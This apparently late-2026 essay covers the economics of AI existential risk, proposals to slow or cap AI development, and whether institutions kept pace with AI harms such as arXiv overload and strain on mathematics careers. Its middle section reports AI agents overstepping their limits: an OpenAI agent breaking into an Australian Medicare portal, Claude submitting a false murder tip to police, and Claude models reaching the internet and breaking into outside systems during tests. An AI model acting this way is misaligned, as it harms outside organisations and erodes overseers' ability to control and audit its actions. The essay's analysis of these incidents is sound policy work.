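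The argument also applies only when everything accelerates at once. Suppose the yearly risk is A divided by (1 + t)², where t is time and the divisor represents safety measures that improve on their own schedule. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of survival. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI is a plausible example, since companies can speed up its development much more easily than legislatures can speed up laws.

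Speed has a different effect on step risk. If people develop a technology twice as fast, the risk per year may rise, but the dangerous period is half as long. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as in Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, speed doesn't change the total risk, because each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives. If ζ is above 1, faster development increases the total risk. Stopping altogether is safest in either case, because people never take the later steps.

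Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that, with a good planner, a brief acceleration can reduce total risk even at a higher ζ, once society has begun to give up consumption for safety. In their example, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 5. But they warn that this relies on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as testing waste water for new diseases, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory must buy separately.

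A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that if the risk is low today and the coming peak is very high, staying at today's level might be better than going through the peak. In the model, any constant risk is eventually fatal, but that can take a long time. At 0.01 percent a year, humanity would survive for 10,000 years on average. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer that to risking the peak, but not someone who gives equal weight to the next million years.

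Growth looks worse still if nobody spends on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI speeds up growth and the risk of extinction rises with consumption. When γ is above 1, the planner will accept very little of this risk, however fast the growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the value of extra consumption declines, and in their model this makes growth safe. It leads to a different choice here because the planner can avoid the danger only by not building the AI.

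### What a year of safety research could buy

AI companies are arguing about months rather than the centuries covered by the growth model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

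The numbers are judgments, not measurements, and most come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent.

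Without any safety research, the state risk from the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it nearly six times. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months. The two promises together allow 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the example assumes, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

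Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI along its original path. The company's computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the path with an eighth of it instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent or less. Customers would get no service for two and a half years, so over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received.

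Slowing down can be worse than going at full speed if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer running dangerous systems. A one-year pause in development at the start would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Three-quarters of the danger in the example comes in the last three months, so an extra month of ordinary safety research is most valuable at the start and does more harm than good after about month 16.

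Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour speed and Gan finds large benefits in delay, but they vary different things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model speeds up every technology together, including those that make people safer, while Gan's delays one dangerous technology as safety research continues. Both models imply that waiting adds state risk, and neither supports slowing everything, including safety work and the supply of computing power. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar choice in an earlier model by Jones, in which growth competes with safety for the same inventors but is not harmful in itself.

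Gan's main calculations also assume that the danger ends when the 18-month path is complete, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, delays late in the path become more worthwhile, because anything people learn before the path ends keeps protecting them afterward.

### From relinquishment to pacing

The argument about deliberate slowing is much older than these models. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*, partly in response to a conversation with Kurzweil. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use these technologies without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most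 dangerous technologies or pursue some of the knowledge behind them. He saw the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons as an encouraging precedent.

Kurzweil answered Bill Joy in *The Singularity Is Near* that giving up whole fields of technology would deprive people of cures and other benefits, and that only a totalitarian government could enforce it. He argued that the work would also move underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. The two men sometimes agreed, and in 2005 they jointly criticised the publication of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

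The history of biological weapons partly supports both views. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and most countries have never built one. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge programme for about two decades. An agreement can prevent much dangerous work and still fail to stop a determined cheat. If a technology could destroy everyone, a single cheat may be enough to cause that outcome.

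In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies themselves began to argue for slowing down. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* recounts that Amodei called for it in September and that Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month for safety and security work. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are far shorter than Joy had in mind, and neither company proposed to give up the technology.

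On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), these would restrict how far AI may exceed human intelligence and would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first test would be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

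Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI designed to follow human intentions could escape control if it went far enough beyond human understanding. On this view, the danger depends on the gap between people and machines. It would be a state risk that lasted as long as the gap did, which does not fit the idea of a brief time of perils.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that their plan leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. A few hours earlier, Amodei had proposed a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. In Ord's terms, this wait would set a legal minimum for the generation time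 of the feedback loop.

Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Pachocki reported its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for the model behind the first ChatGPT to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. He argued that new abilities, including the recent ones in mathematics and hacking, appear as this number falls.

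Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also leaves out improvements made after a model's initial training on text, such as learning to reason step by step.

The omission is serious because a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two models, almost three years apart, had similar perplexity scores, and that nearly all of the progress between them came from later training. Also, no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a regulator could not know in advance which score was dangerous.

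A limit on perplexity might also push companies to do more of this later training, because perplexity doesn't measure the gains from it. Zvi still considers perplexity very useful to track, and notes that OpenAI has again been getting large gains from initial training since GPT-5.3.

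## Whether institutions are keeping pace with AI

People who want to slow AI down usually argue that institutions need more time to adjust to it. The events of 2026 are an early test of that argument, because governments, police, publishers and universities all had to deal with new problems caused by AI within a few months.

Here, lag means the time between a harm and the response to it, during which somebody has to detect the harm, tell the people responsible for dealing with it, and get them to act. An institution fails if it stops doing its job. A police tip line has failed if detectives can no longer find the real tips among the false ones, but not if it receives one false tip and discards it. An institution has adjusted once new rules, staff or tools let it do its job under the new conditions, not when it announces them. Ogburn measured the lag over industrial accidents up to the general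 adoption of compensation laws, not the first proposal for one.

In some cases, no institution was ever responsible for a problem. In mid-2026, for instance, no Australian law specifically required AI companies to report misbehaving agents. The lack of an institution can do as much harm as the failure of one, but it is not evidence that AI has caused any institution to fail.

### Two incidents that the victims missed

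Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurer. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message after almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

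The other incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

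| Interval | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event to discovery by the AI company | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Discovery to telling the agency | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day for Medicare because it starts from the American date.

Most of the delay in both cases came before the AI company knew what had happened. Neither agency discovered the problem on its own. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The Philadelphia police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The delay therefore depended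 mainly on how soon the companies searched their own records.

OpenAI said it spent the month before its email "validating and investigating the facts", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers did not intend. When OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, it put cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", which would explain why its first six reports did not mention Medicare.

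Searching the records is itself difficult. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three break-ins at outside organisations but missed a fourth, from January. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for an outside check by METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. No human team could have read so many, but Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, and outsiders have to trust the result.

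In the Philadelphia case, institutions lagged but did not fail. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, and The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that officials did not explain why. A more convincing tip might have got through. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judged the real-world impact of this and similar cases to be minimal, though the police called the delay "unacceptable". The company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

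The Medicare portal failed to keep an intruder out, but this kind of failure is familiar. Human hackers had already done far more damage in Australia. In 2022, for example, a breach at the insurer Medibank exposed data on about 9.7 million current and former customers. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen any patient's records.

### New laws, old laws and postponed laws

On 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

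Australia has responded quickly, but its institutions have not yet adjusted. The recommendation on AI incident reporting is only that the government "consider" a mandatory system with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

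The delay also looks longer when counted from the first official call for a law. A Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended dedicated legislation for high-risk uses of AI, explicitly including general-purpose models. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response more than sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 had already dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory rules.

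Ministers had heard warnings before they made that choice. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for a report that favoured regulation, said that most of the 64 experts consulted found existing law inadequate for all five AI threats they assessed. But in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the law professor Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed the government's plan to look for gaps in existing law first, because AI has so many uses. The absence of a law in June 2026 therefore reflected a decision to wait as well as slowness.

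The size of the gap in the law is also unclear. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the federal police's stated reason for not investigating was that nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia already prohibits computer intrusion, but intent may be hard to prove when a company's software does something the company did not ask for.

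The European Union started much earlier, with the European Commission proposing its AI Act in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. On 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes these powers.

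At almost the same time, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, which are sixteen and twelve months later than planned. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans apps that create fake nude images of people. The EU passed the amendment about eight months after the Commission proposed it, so its lawmakers can act fast when they agree.

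Even a law already in force may not cover the problems that arise. The AI Act mainly regulates products that companies put on the market, but the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were often undergoing internal tests. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). The European Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg.

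The United States reached a similar stage without passing a new law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began a probe in the summer and had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which dates from 1938. Broad old laws can reduce lag because officials don't have to wait for a legislature to foresee each new technology. But consumer law fits some of these problems badly. The FTC can investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety, but an agent that breaks into a government portal may not harm any customer.

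Voluntary rules are even faster to adopt. In September the heads of leading technology companies signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding". The agreement is the kind of soft law that Marchant recommends, and it has the weakness he concedes.

### Too many papers

The number of papers is a problem for scholarly publishing. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before journals review them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions belong there but do not review them in depth. This system relied on the effort of writing a paper to limit the number of submissions.

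| September | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 |
| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2025 | 26,646 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took about eight years and the next took two. The 2025 figure comes from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* and the others come from Boboris (2026). Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* announced a limit of two submissions per person per month from 1 October. It called the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

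Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteers at 150 to 300, so each would have had to check 135 to 270 papers in September. One paper had four pages and fifty subsections, some of them empty. A moderator can reject such a paper quickly but still has to look at it.

The cap did not stop the growth. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education (November 2026) reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. The day after the cap began, the science blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can get around it by taking turns.

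One month's submission total is a poor test of the policy, however. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. The Insider, which quotes him, adds that rejected papers count towards the cap. The cap could reduce moderators' work even while the total rises, if more people each submit one or two papers. Authors' waiting times and the number of worthless papers that get through would be better measures of whether the archive still works.

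A correct paper can also be of little use. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complains that many AI-written papers do not help people understand the mathematics, and says nobody can now look through each day's new papers without AI tools. Some mathematicians have responded with a website called Hexagon, which collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that people still need to check and understand, and which could become a new institution alongside arXiv. For now, arXiv is adjusting under strain. It still publishes papers on an enormous scale, but it has had to ration access, including for honest authors who write a lot. Xataka notes that part of the strain predates AI, because the number of papers was already growing faster than the supply of reviewers.

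### A profession that may lose its newcomers

Mathematics students train by working for years on unsolved problems. Solving one shows their ability, and universities use the results to decide whom to hire. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, by running about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not recognised this one. A student who chose a problem in 2023 now risks losing several years' work if AI solves it first, which could take less than a week.

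Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from almost 60 institutions. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that about 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen since mid-July, while 9 percent said it had risen. According to Aaj Tak, about 76 percent expected permanent university jobs to become harder to get, a similar share felt less motivated to work on hard problems, and some had become reluctant to share unfinished research. If that reluctance spreads, it will damage the open exchange of ideas that the profession depends on.

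The respondents also criticised the leaders of their profession. According to VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*, one wanted research institutions to offer guidance instead of platitudes. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a total of $15 million for a fund to support mathematicians, and OpenAI has set up an advisory group on its mathematical work. Neither measure gives universities a new way to train or choose young mathematicians.

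Mathematics seems the most likely of these cases to be an institution that breaks before its replacement exists. But the survey measured whether people expected to stay, not whether they left. Someone whose estimated chance of staying fell from 60 to 55 percent counts the same as someone whose chance fell from 60 to 5 percent. Worried people may also have been more likely to answer an online form. Almost all the answers came before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of further results, so the mood may since have worsened, or recovered as people found new kinds of work. Enrolments and resignations over the next few years will be better evidence.

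### Breakdown or ordinary adjustment?

A pessimist can point out that in both incidents the public depended on the company that caused the problem to find and report it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the detection of a software vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. At that speed, attackers would have had more than enough time to exploit a vulnerability before Services Australia opened OpenAI's email. The EU is postponing rules for high-risk systems while the technology advances, and young mathematicians are losing faith in their careers while no one has yet designed new ones.

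An optimist can answer that the harm was small and the responses were fast. The Australian government promised a regulator two months after OpenAI's email, whereas American workers waited 45 to 65 years for accident compensation. When security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language in October, Australian officials took several government websites offline and urgently patched them. The FTC needed no new law, and arXiv changed its rules without needing a legislature's approval.

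The comparison with accident compensation makes Australia look faster than it is, because Ogburn counted the delay until the laws were in place. Counted from the Senate committee's report, Australia's delay has already lasted two years. But the optimist is right that only mathematics shows early signs of an institution ceasing to work, and even those are uncertain. The pessimist's case is strongest for incident reporting, where the main problem is that nobody outside the companies can reliably detect what their agents do.

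Nobody can estimate the usual lag before discovery from these cases, because they exclude incidents that haven't been found yet. In December 2026, for example, every known incident from June will have taken less than six months to discover. Incidents that take longer to discover are still missing, so the average lag looks too short. Incident counts are also unreliable, because a company that searches its records carefully will report more incidents than a careless one, even if its agents behave better.

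Two delays of about 80 days are also too few to tell whether institutions are getting slower or faster. That would require measuring such delays over several years and comparing them with those for ordinary computer break-ins, which also often go unnoticed for months. Even a constant delay would matter more if technology sped up as much as Forethought expects.

How institutions handle small harms is also weak evidence of how they would handle large ones. A spam filter that catches one clumsy tip may be useless against thousands of plausible ones. But a government that takes nine days to pass on news of a harmless breach might react within hours if hospitals stopped working.

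### When governments become open to drastic measures

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects the greatest danger to come from the decisions governments make once AI disrupts politics. He imagines a period of some years when AI that can do human-level work is widely used but superintelligence has not yet arrived. He thinks voters and politicians will care intensely about AI by then, so governments will consider measures that seem impossible today, some prudent and others disastrous. He compares the period to pouring the concrete of a dam, because mistakes made then will be very hard to correct later.

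Leicht gives three reasons to expect bad decisions. Workers who lose their jobs may demand crude restrictions or welfare schemes that governments cannot afford. Countries without access to the best AI may fear falling behind and attack a rival before it grows stronger, as he thinks Germany did in 1914. And officials who do not understand the technology will face too many alarms at once to tell which matter. He therefore recommends preparing for job losses, sharing access to AI widely and improving governments' expertise. He thinks it is too early to write detailed policies for superintelligence because nobody knows enough about it.

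Australia's experience supports the part of his argument about openness to drastic measures. In December 2025 the government rejected mandatory AI rules. Eleven months later, after a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor, it promised a regulator and was considering criminal penalties. Whether these measures are good is less clear. The threat of prosecution could make companies supervise their agents more closely, but could also discourage them from searching old records for incidents they would then have to report. The government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would reduce this problem.

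The same case suggests a limit to Leicht's advice about waiting. When the breach made new rules politically possible, Australian ministers already had the Senate committee's 2024 recommendations. Governments in a hurry tend to use available proposals, so it helps if somebody has worked them out in advance. This applies better to familiar problems such as incident reporting than to superintelligence, where early proposals may rest on wrong guesses about the technology.

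Leicht's argument also depends on the order and timing of events. He says it does not apply to a rapid intelligence explosion, which would leave governments little time to make any decision. Slow adoption could weaken it too. If most businesses take decades to adopt AI while the leading companies use it to build superintelligence, the technology could become extremely dangerous before most voters have felt any disruption, and governments might still be unwilling to act.
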